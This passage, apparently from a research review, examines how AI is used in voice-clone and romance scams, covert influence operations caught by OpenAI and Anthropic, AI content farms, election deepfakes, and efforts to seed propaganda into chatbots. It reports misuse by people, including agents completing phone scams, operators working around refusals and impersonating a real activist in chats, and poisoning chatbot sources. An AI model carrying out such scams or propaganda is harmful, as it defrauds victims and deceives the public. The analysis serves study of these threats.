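Copying the voice of someone the victim knows is harder, because the victim can compare it with memory. Studies of known voices are small so far. In *Known-Voice Cloning and the Limits of Personality Transfer for Character Design* (2026), people who watched an animated character speak in a cloned voice often recognised the person they knew, but remarked on how the voice differed from the original. *Acoustic and perceptual differences between standard and accented speech* (2026) reports that listeners found clones of accented speakers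 less like the originals than clones of standard speakers. The clones were easier to understand than the original recordings, especially when the speaker had an accent. A scammer might therefore find it harder to pass as a relative with a strong accent, but a scammer who has an accent himself might be easier to understand through a cloned voice.

Larger tests are under way. In *VIPBench* (2026), 1,290 English-speaking listeners judged whether pairs of recordings, some of them clones, came from the same speaker. These listeners could concentrate on the voice. A grandmother who gets a call that sounds like her grandson crying also has to deal with a bad line and a frightening story, so she may accept a clone that a listener in the study would reject. These studies test whether people recognize a voice, which is one part of trust, and do not show how often such a call would work.

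Holding a conversation with the victim also takes labour and skill. *Voice-Enabled AI Agents can Perform Common Scams* (2024) reports that AI agents completed 36% of attempts at phone scams such as emptying a bank account. Many failures came from speech transcription errors, and others from difficulty navigating a bank's website. Better software can fix both problems, and the 36% figure is two years old.

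### An app and a life's savings

The app in the romance experiment was safe and came from an official app store, and the volunteers could delete it a minute later. Coverage in August 2026 made the experiment sound closer to theft than it was, with Gaetano (2026) calling the app "sketchy" in *Study finds bots more effective scammers than humans*.

The experiment's stand-in is relevant because victims of these scams usually have to sign up to a fake investment platform before they can lose money, and getting them to do so takes the kind of trust the experiment measured. Sending money is different because someone about to transfer $20,000 has reasons to sleep on it, ask a relative or search for the platform's name, and their bank may query the transfer. There is a hint of this difference in the trust scores, though from only 22 people. The AI's lead was clearest on whether volunteers could confide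 in their partner and weaker on whether the partner would keep a promise, which is closer to what someone sending money needs to believe.

So we can infer almost nothing from the 46% about what share of people would hand over savings. The AI's advantage over the human partner is somewhat more likely to carry over to that decision, if both decisions depend on the same trust. The gangs evidently regard the last step, extracting the money, as harder. Insiders consistently described it as too important to automate and as a job for senior specialists, who have to improvise when a victim resists.

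A fraudster can profit from a rate far below 46%, however. Suppose a victim loses $10,000, which is modest for this kind of scam, and a month of automated conversation costs $5. One payer in 2,000 would cover the cost of the conversations. Human scammers already find enough payers to keep scam compounds in business, and a model could be profitable without being more convincing than they are. The fraudster would still need accounts to write from, people who answer, and someone to receive the money.

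## Influence operations caught using AI: what they produced and whom they reached

Outside the trials, propagandists have to find their own audiences. Takedown reports from OpenAI and Anthropic describe what propagandists produced with the companies' models and estimate how far it spread, usually as a category on the Breakout Scale.

### The Breakout Scale

Investigators can rarely tell whether an operation changed anyone's mind. They don't know what the operator hoped to achieve, many other things affect opinion, and they usually discover an operation when it is already under way. *The Breakout Scale* (Nimmo, 2020) instead proposed tracking where a message travels, because a message can't influence a community that never sees it. The operator first plants the message in one community, such as a politician's supporters on one platform. A breakout happens when other people carry it into another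 community.

| Category | How far the message got | One of Nimmo's examples |
|---|---|---|
| One | One platform, no breakout | A Polish campaign on Twitter that produced 15,000 tweets in a few minutes and died within hours |
| Two | One platform with a breakout, or several platforms without one | Spamouflage, a pro-Chinese network with hundreds of accounts, which got reactions only from its own members |
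| Three | Breakouts on several platforms, but not into mainstream news | The Pizzagate conspiracy theory before newspapers covered it |
| Four | Mainstream news media | A false story about Qatar's World Cup from a fake Iranian-run website, which Reuters briefly reported |
| Five | A celebrity or politician repeats it | The musician Roger Waters calling the White Helmets, a Syrian rescue group, fake |
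| Six | A policy response or other concrete action, or a call for violence | The Democratic Party emails that Russian intelligence leaked in 2016, after which party officials resigned |

A category describes an operation at one moment, so an operation can move up a category and later drop. Nimmo also counts hostile coverage, since a newspaper that mocks a fake account still introduces it to new readers. A call for violence puts an operation in Category Six even if nobody obeys. In May 2016 the Internet Research Agency organised two opposing rallies in Houston and told people attending one that they could bring firearms. Fewer than a dozen people came to that rally and about 60 to the other, and nobody was hurt.

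The categories rank channels, not the number of people reached. One article in a small regional newspaper can move an operation to Category Four, while a network with a million followers stays in Category Three until a journalist or politician picks up its message. According to *Towards A New Toolkit for Measuring AI-Enabled Influence Operations*, a paper presented at a 2026 machine-learning conference, the scale works for operations that need to go viral but has shown its limits with others. For example, a campaign to mislead a committee of diplomats could succeed with an audience of twenty.

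### What takedown reports can show

Anthropic can see operators choose targets and write posts, but to learn what happened next it has to search the internet for matching content and ask other companies. It often closes accounts before their owners have published much, so a low rating may mean that nobody was interested or that the operation had barely begun.

Operators also divide their work among several companies' models, as OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) noted, so each company sees only part of it. A refusal doesn't necessarily stop an operation either. In October 2025 a ChatGPT user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked for help with a campaign to discredit Sanae Takaichi, now Japan's prime minister, and the model refused. At the end of the month the same user asked it to polish a status report on the campaign, which is how OpenAI learned that the campaign had apparently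 gone ahead without ChatGPT.

Some cases start with tips from outsiders. All Eyes on Wagner, a project that investigates the Russian mercenary group Wagner, tipped off Anthropic about a Russian operation in the Central African Republic. OpenAI tipped off Anthropic about one in Kenya, and Meta gave OpenAI the lead on a set of fake African news pages. An operation that nobody has noticed is less likely to appear in a report.

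Much of the evidence about impact comes from the operators themselves, who want to impress superiors or customers. A Turkish technology company sold a platform for manipulating Malaysian politics, with about 1,000 fake accounts on X. Its dashboard reported millions of views for one senior official's account. Anthropic could not verify the figure, and the software had a setting for how many artificial views each target should receive.

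The companies also have interests of their own. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes two campaigns from China, one of which blamed data centres for rising electricity bills. The security news site CyberScoop pointed out that OpenAI has tried to raise money for data centres and so is not neutral about them. Still, OpenAI found no meaningful spread beyond the campaigns' own accounts and did not blame foreign propaganda for Americans' opposition to data centres. OpenAI also concluded in February 2026 that the accounts posting a text matter more than whether AI wrote it. That conclusion suits a company that sells AI, so the evidence for it needs checking.

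### Output against reach

The table compares what twelve operations produced with what investigators could see of their reach. The cases Anthropic found come from its September 2026 report. The others come from OpenAI's February and June reports, its *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026), and its *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, published in October.

| Operation | Output | Visible reach | Category |
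|---|---|---|---|
| Kenyan political campaign (Anthropic) | Tweets in batches of 50 | None beyond fake accounts and local influencers | One |
| Chinese campaign on tariffs and technology (OpenAI) | Short comments and cartoons | Little or no engagement | One |
| LKM Company's news sites (Anthropic) | At least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages | Little engagement | Two |
| Iranian exile group (Anthropic) | Articles, animated speakers, chats in a real activist's name | The group's own media and accounts | Two |
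| Fake news in Bangladesh (Anthropic) | At least 1,500 headlines and 300 false stories | Videos on several channels, no wider audience found | Three |
| UAE-linked campaign (Anthropic) | UN testimony, dossiers, posts for about 300 accounts | Several platforms; delivery of the testimony uncertain | Three |
| International Burke Institute (OpenAI) | Promotional posts | Few views; Telegram channels with 10,000 to 20,000 followers | Three, low end |
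| Rybar network (OpenAI) | Posts in Russian, English and Spanish | From 57 views to more than 150,000 | Three, top end |
| "Dr Manuel Godsin" (OpenAI) | Long articles and Facebook posts | 53 articles on news sites; at most about 3,000 Facebook followers | Four, low end |
| Radio in the Central African Republic (Anthropic) | Scripts, posts, staff contracts | Daily FM broadcasts and local news outlets | Four |
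| Invented Iranian journalists (OpenAI) | Articles under at least seven names | Almost 100 articles in about a dozen outlets | Four |
| Latin American research centre (OpenAI) | Fake leaks and internal reports | Fact-checks and official denials | Five |

More output did not bring more reach. LKM's sites published about 90 times as many articles as the invented Iranian journalists placed, but got a lower rating. The Bangladeshi operation's known output came from about 100 runs of one program, each of which produced 15 headlines and three false stories. One person ran the program through 29 Claude accounts to support a party that had lost power in 2024. Anthropic found no proof that the party was involved.

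The ratings are too imprecise to compare operations in neighbouring categories. Nimmo's Category Three requires breakouts, but Anthropic put the Bangladeshi operation there because matching videos appeared on several platforms, though it found no evidence that anyone beyond the accounts posting them was watching. By Nimmo's definition, the operation belongs in Category Two. The Iranian exile group was rated Two despite having television, satellite and shortwave radio, while the Central African operation was rated Four for an FM station that also fed local news outlets. Sources also differ on the two June campaigns. OpenAI's report gives only one rating, a Category One at the end of the part about tariffs, while CyberScoop reported a One and a Two.

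### Staff, languages and paperwork

AI most clearly reduced the labour these operations needed. The Kenyan campaign depended on one person, who supplied the talking points and had Claude turn them into tweets that sounded spontaneous. The same person used the same template to advertise shops. Four people producing copy for Russian state media had Claude translate and reframe news for readers in Moldova, Latin America and Africa, and write captions for the English-language broadcaster RT. Anthropic estimates that each of them produced much more than one employee could alone, but it did not measure the difference.

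Operators also worked in languages they may not have known well. Staff of three Iranian propaganda institutions produced material in Farsi, Arabic, Urdu, Malay, Spanish and English and planned to cover 20 languages. Operators of the Chinese campaign on tariffs asked in Chinese for posts in English, Italian, Japanese and the traditional Chinese characters used in Taiwan.

Operators who did not use a good model still revealed their origins. The International Burke Institute, which claimed to be a community of experts in Israel, published an article about Germany's "Svetofor coalition". *Svetofor* is Russian for "traffic light", the nickname of a former German governing coalition. ChatGPT had not written the article, and OpenAI concluded that someone had probably machine-translated it from a Slavic language.

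Better language did not bring an audience by itself. The Chinese campaign against Takaichi began with a clumsy Japanese hashtag, and accounts posting the same images later used a more idiomatic one. OpenAI found no significant engagement with either, and no video with the hashtag had more than four views.

Operators also used AI for office work. The Russian-speaking operator in the Central African Republic had Claude write contracts that required the radio station's staff to be loyal to the country's president and to Russia. Claude also produced job descriptions, a scoring system for journalists' articles and advice on whom to dismiss. The Iranian institutions used Claude for doctrine manuals, target databases and a plan for the Supreme Leader's funeral. According to NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026), the Russians working on Latin America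 seemed to use ChatGPT mostly to write reports for their superiors.

Anthropic argues that such documents would otherwise have needed a staffed programme office. That may be true, but a well-written manual does not necessarily help an operation reach readers. AI also did not replace staff everywhere. The Chinese user's status reports described an effort that had at least hundreds of operators and thousands of fake accounts, and that ran Chinese AI models on its own machines.

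No company compared an operation's output before and after it adopted AI, but *Generative Propaganda* (Wack, Ehrett and colleagues, 2025) did this for one website. DCWeekly posed as an American news outlet and had ties to Russia. At first it mostly republished other outlets' articles with few changes. In September 2023 its operators began using an OpenAI model to rewrite them.

After DCWeekly switched to AI, it published more articles on a wider range of subjects. In a survey experiment, readers found articles from this period about as persuasive as earlier ones.

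The rise in output may have other causes. Hamas attacked Israel a few weeks after the switch, which gave any site covering world affairs more to write about that autumn. This is less of a problem for the survey result, but the earlier articles were an unusual baseline because DCWeekly had largely copied them from other outlets. The AI-written articles matched them, which shows that a model can disguise a copied article without making it less persuasive, but not that AI made the propaganda more persuasive. The survey also didn't measure how many people visited the site.

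The operators of the Burke Institute mostly copied articles without rewriting them, which took even less effort than writing with AI. OpenAI examined 36 articles that the institute's website linked to its supposed experts and found that 34 came from elsewhere on the internet. Some were credited to the wrong author, including one on migration policy that was attributed to an Australian professor of food chemistry.

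### Channels that already had an audience

The operators who reached the most people usually had a channel before they used AI. Anthropic found the widest genuine reach where state media carried the material. The Wagner Group set up and funded Radio Lengo Songo, the FM station in the Central African Republic, in 2017, according to All Eyes on Wagner. The operator also got airtime on the national broadcaster in exchange for places on a Russian training programme for journalists. AI made the scripts cheaper, but the station and the deal came from years of Russian investment.

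The same holds for the four people writing for Russian state media, which would have had its audience anyway. Their material appeared on the Telegram channel Sputnik Moldova, through the news agency RIA Novosti, and at least once on air. Other pro-Kremlin outlets then repeated some of the stories, which made one claim seem to have several independent sources. A post that Anthropic could match to Claude's output had about 2,000 views on Telegram. Anthropic did not rate these cases and could not tell how much of the outlets' total output came through Claude.

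OpenAI based its conclusion about accounts on the case of Rybar, a Russian network whose main Telegram channel has about 1.4 million subscribers. One of the network's ChatGPT users generated seven tweets from a single prompt, and OpenAI found six of them on X, each on a different account. The most popular got more than 150,000 views on an account with over 600,000 followers, and the least popular got 57 views on an account with 827 followers. The larger account had about 725 times as many followers, and its tweet got about 2,600 times as many views.

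OpenAI inferred that follower counts mattered more than the fact that AI wrote the tweets. It is reasonable to think follower counts mattered. All the tweets came from one prompt, so differences in writing are unlikely to explain a 2,600-fold gap. But AI wrote every tweet, so the comparison can't show whether AI text does better or worse than human text. That would require comparing AI-written and human-written posts from the same accounts. OpenAI also gave figures for only two of the six tweets, and one tweet can spread widely by luck.

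Rybar also sold its services. One proposal covered election interference, apparently in Africa, with local agents and large public events. The most ambitious project had a budget of up to $600,000 a year. The proposals offered clients a network of amplifiers, paid articles in French-language media and people on the ground, rather than posts in bulk. In Musser's model, a usable AI-assisted post costs about nine cents, so $600,000 would buy more than six million of them. OpenAI found no sign that Rybar carried out the work in Africa.

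### Borrowed newspapers and borrowed people

Operators without a channel of their own often used someone else's. A user who probably worked from Russia wrote articles criticising the West and placed them on African news sites, many under the name of Dr Manuel Godsin, supposedly a graduate of the University of Bergen. OpenAI found no credible evidence that he exists, and his photograph matched one of a law student from St Petersburg. The same user had little success on Facebook, where one page had about 3,000 followers before Meta removed it and three newer ones had almost none.

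Another operation in OpenAI's February report defended Konstantin Rudnev, an alleged Russian cult leader under arrest in Argentina. Its Facebook posts typically got fewer than ten reactions, but some of its articles appeared in regional Argentine newspapers. OpenAI could not establish how they got there. It rated both operations at the low end of Category Four because of these articles.

The operation behind the invented Iranian journalists used the same method on a larger scale, pitching articles about the war between the United States and Iran. Johnson (2026) reported in *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks* that the outlets were small to medium-sized and that the articles often drew few comments or reactions. The articles still carried the operators' message under a real publication's name, which posts from a fake account on X can't do. OpenAI judged that the operation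 looked like a commercial firm's work for a client.

The Latin American operation went furthest in using real people. Its Russian operators used an invented woman, Mia Clark, as the head of a Social Research Center. *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026) reports that the centre claimed to study the Indian diaspora in Latin America and hired local people who apparently did not know that Russians were in charge. These employees, not ChatGPT, produced much of what the centre published. AI may have helped the operators pose as a foreign employer, but they still had to hire and pay real researchers to make the front believable.

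Alongside the centre, the Russian operators spread forgeries. During protests against Bolivia's government in May 2026, they released a fake recording in which a state water company employee warned that the authorities were about to cut off water to La Paz, which the government publicly denied. In Ecuador, fact-checkers had to rebut a video claiming that the government was recruiting citizens to fight for Ukraine. Denials like these helped earn the operation its Category Five. They are good evidence that the stories had spread beyond the operators' accounts, but not that people believed them, since people who saw a denial were also told that the story was false.

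Borrowing can also work on a very small scale. Anthropic linked one operation to the People's Mojahedin Organization of Iran, an exiled opposition group. Its operators had Claude study about 8,400 of a real activist's Telegram posts and then chat with his contacts in his name. Anthropic believes the contacts did not know they weren't talking to him. This gave the operators access to people who already trusted the activist. The operation was rated Category Two on the Breakout Scale, which doesn't measure that kind of trust.

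A campaign that Anthropic traced to officials of the United Arab Emirates was aimed at an even smaller audience. Its operator copied the identity of a real Swiss organisation to create a front charity and borrowed the name of a Sudanese human rights group. Claude then wrote testimony for two people to deliver at the UN Human Rights Council. Neither speech mentioned the Emirates, which Anthropic describes as favouring one side in Sudan's war. Anthropic lists testimony "delivered in a live UN Human Rights Council session" among its general trends, but in its account of this case it says it cannot confirm that the speeches were given. If they were, the hard part was finding two people the council would hear, and a language model could not supply them.

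### Whether low reach means that distribution is the limit

Most of the operations reached few people. This may be because distribution is the main limit on propaganda, but low reach has several other possible causes.

One explanation is that the companies closed the operations too soon. That is enough to explain operations that had hardly begun, but it is less convincing for LKM Company. The agency registered its sites within ten weeks in mid-2025, and they were publishing nearly identical articles by 11 September. Anthropic's report covers accounts that Anthropic closed from December onwards, so the sites had at least eleven weeks to find readers. A new site may need longer, especially if it depends on search engines, and LKM designed its articles to climb search rankings. The articles may also have been useful in other ways, for instance as material for chatbots to repeat.

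Spamouflage is a better test because it has run for years. Nimmo put it in Category Two in 2020, before generative AI was widely available. The Chinese police user's reports described a website that OpenAI had earlier linked to Spamouflage, and the campaign against Takaichi resembled the network's older work. The campaign did not lack staff, and a refusal by ChatGPT didn't stop it. Yet the most popular image that OpenAI found from it on the art site Pixiv had 108 views. The user reported that platforms removed almost 200 of the campaign's accounts within days. We would expect these results if the scarce input is accounts that survive and have followers.

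Some operators may not need readers, because they can succeed by reporting the number of posts to a superior or client without persuading anybody. OpenAI thought the operation defending Rudnev was designed to create the appearance of engagement. The operation's managers demanded 20 posts a day from each fake account, along with daily progress reports. In such cases, making writing easier increases the number of posts reported but not the operation's influence, however well the posts are distributed.

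Takedown reports cover only the operations that were caught. They may miss careful operators with large audiences, which would make influence operations look less successful than they are. They could also exaggerate the usual reach, because stories that reach newspapers attract investigators and companies prefer to publish notable cases. Nobody knows which effect is larger, so the share of reported operations in each category is no guide to how often propaganda succeeds.

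Comparisons within a single operation avoid much of this problem because the operator, the AI and the chance of getting caught are roughly constant. They suggest that distribution is the bottleneck. Godsin's articles appeared on established sites, while the same operator's Facebook pages stayed almost empty. The operation defending Rudnev had the same result in Argentina. According to NPR, OpenAI found that, among the October cases, campaigns that placed stories in established media seemed to reach more people than those that relied on fake accounts. The comparisons are imperfect, since an operator may save the best material for newspapers, but the gap appeared in operations run by different people on different continents.

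The operators' concerns are further evidence. An operator of one of the June campaigns uploaded to ChatGPT a work report about Facebook that covered building believable accounts, combining ordinary posts with paid advertisements, keeping backup accounts and preventing Facebook from connecting them. The Burke Institute's operators used other people's reputations as well as their articles. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The Influence Operation That Ran on Borrowed Reputations* reported that the institute's website listed at least three of the council's current and former experts, none of whom had heard of the institute.

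The planted articles complicate the conclusion, though. Small news sites that publish outside contributors need articles, so an operator who can supply a competent one in the right language may get access to their readers. In such cases, making articles easier to write can also increase reach. Iranian operators had invented journalists before generative AI, but in Nimmo's example from that period they used them to approach real people for interviews. Almost 100 published articles from at least seven invented writers suggest that operators can now use invented journalists on a larger scale. Whether AI caused this is unknown, because nobody has counted planted articles before and after operators adopted it, as Wack and colleagues did for DCWeekly's output. If small outlets turn out to accept far more planted articles than they used to, labour and language were limiting this kind of propaganda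 after all.

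## Measurements of the audience that AI-made political content wins

Most of the operations that AI companies caught reached few people unless they used a channel that already had an audience. But social networks now show people many posts from accounts they don't follow, so a new account can reach millions if a platform's recommendation system promotes one of its posts. If AI-made posts do well in these feeds, AI could help operations reach an audience as well as reduce the labour they need.

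### Audiences from recommendation feeds

DiResta and Goldstein (2024), in *How Spammers and Scammers Leverage AI-Generated Images on Facebook for Audience Growth*, studied 120 Facebook pages that had each posted at least 50 AI-made images. The median page had 71,000 followers. One post, an apparently AI-made picture of a kitchen, got 40 million views and was among the 20 most viewed posts on Facebook in the third quarter of 2023. Facebook's recommendations probably helped, since recommended posts from pages people didn't follow rose from 8% of feed views in the second quarter of 2021 to 24% in the third quarter of 2023.

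These pages had little to do with politics. They posted images of log cabins, children, wood carvings and Jesus, and the spam pages among them sent people to websites full of advertisements. Many also started with an existing audience. Forty-six had changed their names, often from an unrelated subject, and thieves had taken over some of the others. One thief took over a touring band's page with about 9,400 followers, renamed it "Life Nature" and began posting AI images. The page gained about 300,000 followers within a week. DiResta and Goldstein found some pages' growth suspicious, because operators can also buy fake followers.

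Later researchers found AI accounts that seem to have started without an existing audience, and some that covered politics. Stanusch, Degeling and colleagues (2025) followed 354 TikTok accounts that posted almost only AI-made content for *Agentic AI Accounts*. DFRLab's *AI-generated YouTube channels co-opt war coverage to farm nearly two billion views* (2026) describes channels that mixed real news about the war in Ukraine with invented attacks. DFRLab's *AI-generated news channels spread election fraud and separatist narratives in Canada* (2025) covers a similar group. The non-profit Reset Tech studied channels that attacked Britain's Labour Party, and the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre (2025) carries the Guardian's report on that study.

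| Accounts | Views | Political content | Started without an audience? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 354 on TikTok | Over 4.5 billion in total | A minority | Mostly; 78.5% showed only AI-made posts |
| 26 YouTube channels on war and diplomacy | Over 1.8 billion in total, more than 1 billion of them on one channel | Nearly all | Not all; the oldest account dates from 2007 |
| More than 150 anti-Labour YouTube channels | Almost 1.2 billion in 2025 | Nearly all | Unclear |
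| Canadian news channels on YouTube | Over 5 million | Nearly all | Unclear |

Some of these totals overstate the audience that AI content won. DFRLab suspects that the owners of the older war-news channels turned them into AI content farms in 2025, so their lifetime counts may include views from before the switch. The owners of the TikTok accounts could likewise have bought old profiles and deleted the existing posts. Stanusch and colleagues also found their accounts by liking AI videos from a new TikTok profile and recording what the app recommended next, so accounts that nobody watched were unlikely to enter the sample.

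*AI-Generated Faces in the Real World* (2024) searched more broadly for an earlier kind of AI content. It checked nearly 15 million Twitter profile pictures and found 7,723 accounts with AI-made faces. These accounts had fewer followers and less engagement than other accounts, and Twitter suspended them more often.

Even so, feeds can supply views cheaply. The busiest TikTok account, veritaswebb, posted 374 fake news reports in a month, with an average of 23,411 views each, or about 8.8 million in total. Stanusch and colleagues estimate that AI video costs between 8 and 40 cents a second. If each report was an eight-second clip at the highest price, the month's videos cost about $1,200, or 14 cents per thousand views. Even if 99 out of 100 such accounts got no views, the cost across all 100 would be about $14 per thousand. The American political advertisers in the study by Chen and colleagues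 paid $50 per thousand on YouTube.

An advertiser, though, can choose who sees the message, while a feed may show a clip to teenagers in another country who scroll past within a second. The feed's cheap views are useful to an operator who doesn't need to reach particular voters.

Posting more didn't reliably bring more views. On TikTok, the correlation between the two was only 0.20, and none of the ten accounts that posted most was among the ten with the most views. One account posted 187 videos in the month and averaged fewer than 1,300 views. A few hits often drew more views than everything else an account posted. Producing posts with less labour still helps, because an operator can keep trying until the feed promotes one, so in this setting some of the labour saved does lead to wider distribution.

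Platforms can also cut off the audience by closing channels. In January 2026, YouTube closed 16 channels with nearly five billion lifetime views, according to The Next Web's *Nearly 60% of TikTok videos shown to new users are AI slop*. It had already suspended most of the Canadian channels while DFRLab was investigating them. But 23 of the 26 war-news channels were still active when DFRLab published its findings, and new ones with the same features had appeared.

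### Political content made for money

Most AI-made content that draws a large audience is entertainment. On TikTok, the ten most viewed accounts posting such content mainly showed toddlers, animals, cartoons and clickbait stories. Accounts that posted false news also drew large audiences. One account, realscarytok, put real broadcasters' logos on videos of invented events and got 85 million views from 1,333 videos before it disappeared in October 2025.

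In *Characterizing AI-Generated Misinformation on Social Media*, Drolsbach, Demirel and Pröllochs (2025) analysed 82,076 posts on X that users had flagged as misleading through Community Notes, the platform's crowdsourced fact-checking system, between January 2023 and January 2025. The notes identified 6,024 of the posts as AI-made. About 39% of those were about politics, compared with 47% of the other misleading posts.

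Drolsbach and colleagues found that AI-made posts got 12% more impressions and 16% more reposts than the others, after controlling for subject, tone, media and account size. A language model rated 77% of the AI-made posts as hard to believe, against 62% of the others. Across the whole sample, more believable posts tended to get fewer impressions. An absurd picture can spread because it is funny, so high reach is poor evidence that people were deceived.

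The extra reach was also modest, and the accounts that posted AI-made content had large followings. They averaged about 596,000 followers, against 882,000 for the others. The sample leaves out posts that nobody flagged, and it probably misses much AI-written text, which is harder for users to recognise than a strange image.

Money seems to drive much of the political content too. The Guardian's report describes the makers of the anti-Labour videos as opportunists trying to profit from political division. The maker of an anti-Muslim Facebook page told The Bureau of Investigative Journalism (2026) that AI produced all of the page's content, including its name, and that he had paid other creators to teach him how to earn money from it. DFRLab could not establish whether the war-news channels earned anything, but it saw advertisements on their videos. Several of these channels switched together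 from covering Armenia and Azerbaijan to Ukraine, apparently looking for whatever people would watch.

People who make what audiences already want can find an audience more easily than a propagandist who has to push a fixed message. This fits the argument by Simon, Altay and Mercier that demand limits misinformation. But political groups can hire people who have already found an audience. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *Meet the AI rapper funded by a far-right party* (2026) reports that Advance UK paid the group behind Danny Bones, an invented white-nationalist rapper, to make campaign content for the party. Videos of Bones had drawn millions of views.

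The anti-Labour channels are the best evidence that AI-made political content can find a mass audience. Their 56,000 videos averaged about 21,000 views each. If every view had come from Britain, that would be roughly 22 views per adult in 2025. Few of the operations in the takedown reports drew nearly as many views. The figures don't show how many different people watched, or whether they already disliked the government.

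Viewers also shared some of this material. NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news websites, found 73 TikTok accounts making false claims about the British government. In September 2025, 39 of them falsely announced a nationwide curfew. One video of a fake Keir Starmer got 430,000 views and spread to conspiracy-minded accounts.

### Elections in 2024 and 2025

Researchers got their first large set of cases from the 2024 elections. For the Knight First Amendment Institute's *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*, the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan reviewed every case in a database compiled by the magazine WIRED. Half of the cases involved no intent to deceive. For instance, one candidate who had lost his voice openly used a clone of it to speak to voters. For each of the 39 deceptive cases, they estimated that similar content would have cost no more than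 a few hundred dollars to make without AI.

The best-known case was a call to New Hampshire voters in a fake version of Joe Biden's voice. According to PolitiFact's *Not the AI election*, the man who made the call said it took 20 minutes and cost $1. A voice impersonator could have recorded the same message for a little more. The call also needed a list of phone numbers and a way to dial them, which AI did not provide.

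These costs are persuasive evidence about single fakes but weaker evidence about fakes made in large numbers. An operator who wanted 1,000 different videos at $300 each would need $300,000 without AI, and the TikTok accounts show that posting hundreds of videos can get an operator noticed. Kapoor and Narayanan also estimated what it would cost to make similar content without AI, but did not measure how many people saw the fakes.

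VICE's *Did AI Deepfakes Change the 2024 US Election?* reports that the Alan Turing Institute, a British research centre, found just 27 pieces of AI-made content that went viral during that year's European elections, and that the people who saw them mostly agreed with them already. Calcalist reports a similar conclusion about the American election and cites a British survey in which 5.7% of people had come across political deepfakes. People can only report the fakes they recognise, so the true share may be higher.

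Bruce Schneier told PolitiFact that AI also did not drive the two main false stories of the last weeks of the American campaign, about immigrants eating pets and about hurricane relief. He had forecast a wave of AI-run scams the year before, so he was not inclined to dismiss AI. The evidence suggests that nothing AI-made reached a large audience of undecided voters in 2024, but it does not rule out that AI changed some votes, since surveys rarely detect small effects.

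The studies of 2025 found more views but no better evidence about votes. The Canadian channels promoted claims of election fraud, and DFRLab sampled the channels still active in June, after the April federal election. The TikTok account nocturnal_ai mixed videos for and against candidates in Poland's elections with anti-immigrant scenes, and got 8.4 million views from 109 videos. Nobody connected either set of views to a change in how people voted.

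### The American midterms of 2026

Campaigns bought most of the measured distribution in the midterms. Ridout and Franz (2026), in *We’ve tracked $80M of spending on almost 170 AI‑generated political ads*, counted ads up to early October, and their totals work out to about $470,000 of promotion per ad. Deck (2026), in *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms*, gives the later total and says it was more than 3,000 times the 2024 cycle's. Republican-affiliated groups were behind 90% of the ads.

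The 3,000-fold rise, from at most about $62,000, shows how quickly campaigns adopted AI video, but it doesn't show that AI won them any viewers. Unless an ordinary ad costs hundreds of thousands of dollars to film, AI saved only a small part of the cost of making and showing each one. Campaigns may still gain from making an ad in a day or producing many versions of it. In late October, Dale Leal (2026) wrote in *Political ads made with AI break into the midterms campaign* that the effect on the election was yet to be seen.

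Unpaid content also reached people. In *Paid actors, AI writing*, Tani (2026) describes "ghost creators" whose nearly identical videos attacking Democrats, with scripts performed by real people, reached millions of viewers.

Some of the apparent audience was fake. Political Wire's *Russian Bots Manipulate View Counts On Fake Videos* (2026) quotes a Bloomberg investigation into AI-made clips of Robert De Niro, Julia Roberts and Cher attacking Democrats, which began appearing on X in early September. Russian operators used bots to raise the clips' view counts. They may have hoped that high numbers would impress readers or their own superiors, but they would have had less reason to do this if the clips had plenty of real viewers. Any of the view counts above could be inflated in the same way, although platforms remove some fake views.

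In NewsGuard's *Pay to Say* (2026), 35% of the TikTok influencers the company approached agreed to promote midterm candidates without disclosing the payment. A propagandist who could reach the same audience with AI videos would not need to pay people with real followings.

Political content that gets more engagement may also persuade less. In *Should Candidates Campaign Like Influencers?*, Sui (2026) analysed 16,572 Instagram videos from 200 accounts of candidates for state legislatures and found that an informal visual style predicted more engagement. Sui then used AI to make videos that varied only the style, keeping the candidate's face, voice and message the same. The informal versions did not make viewers feel closer to the candidate, and they made the candidate seem less competent. That may matter less to someone attacking an opponent, since the attacker doesn't need to look fit for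 office.

### Propaganda through chatbots

A propagandist might avoid the feeds altogether by getting chatbots to repeat a message to their users. Researchers suspect that this is the purpose of the Pravda network, a group of about 150 pro-Kremlin websites. The network published over 3.6 million articles in 2024, according to Alliance for Securing Democracy's *Russia exploits AI training data to spread propaganda via chatbots*. It copies all its material from Russian state media and friendly influencers. Few people visit the sites, and The Decoder cites traffic data that give one of them fewer than 1,000 visitors a day. The American Sunlight Project, a research group, concluded that the network seemed to be aimed at chatbots instead of people, according to Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025).

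Two audits tested whether this worked and got very different results. NewsGuard published the first in March 2025. The second, *LLMs grooming or data voids?* (Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues, 2025), came out in October, and the University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2025) summarises its figures.

| | NewsGuard | Alyukov and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbots | Ten | Four: ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok |
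| Questions | 15 false stories that the Pravda network had spread | 13 prompts about Kremlin-linked claims, asked from Manchester and Bern |
| Answers that repeated a false claim | About 33% | 5% |
| Answers that cited Kremlin-linked sites | No comparable figure | 8% |

The first audit included all four chatbots from the second, so the other six might explain the gap. They would account for all of it only if they had repeated false claims in about 52% of their answers while the four did so in 5%. A rate of 52% seems high, though some of the six were less widely used. Companies may also have improved their chatbots in the seven months between the audits.

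The choice of questions probably matters more. NewsGuard picked stories that the network had promoted, so its rate applies only to people who ask about those stories. Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025) list their results by question in *References to Pravda domains by prompt type*. The question "Did Zelensky ban Truth Social?", taken from NewsGuard, led to no references to Pravda sites. When a writer for UTS informally tried that claim and another from NewsGuard's list, ChatGPT and Copilot called both false and linked to fact-checkers. Publicity around the first audit may have helped by giving the chatbots reliable pages to find.

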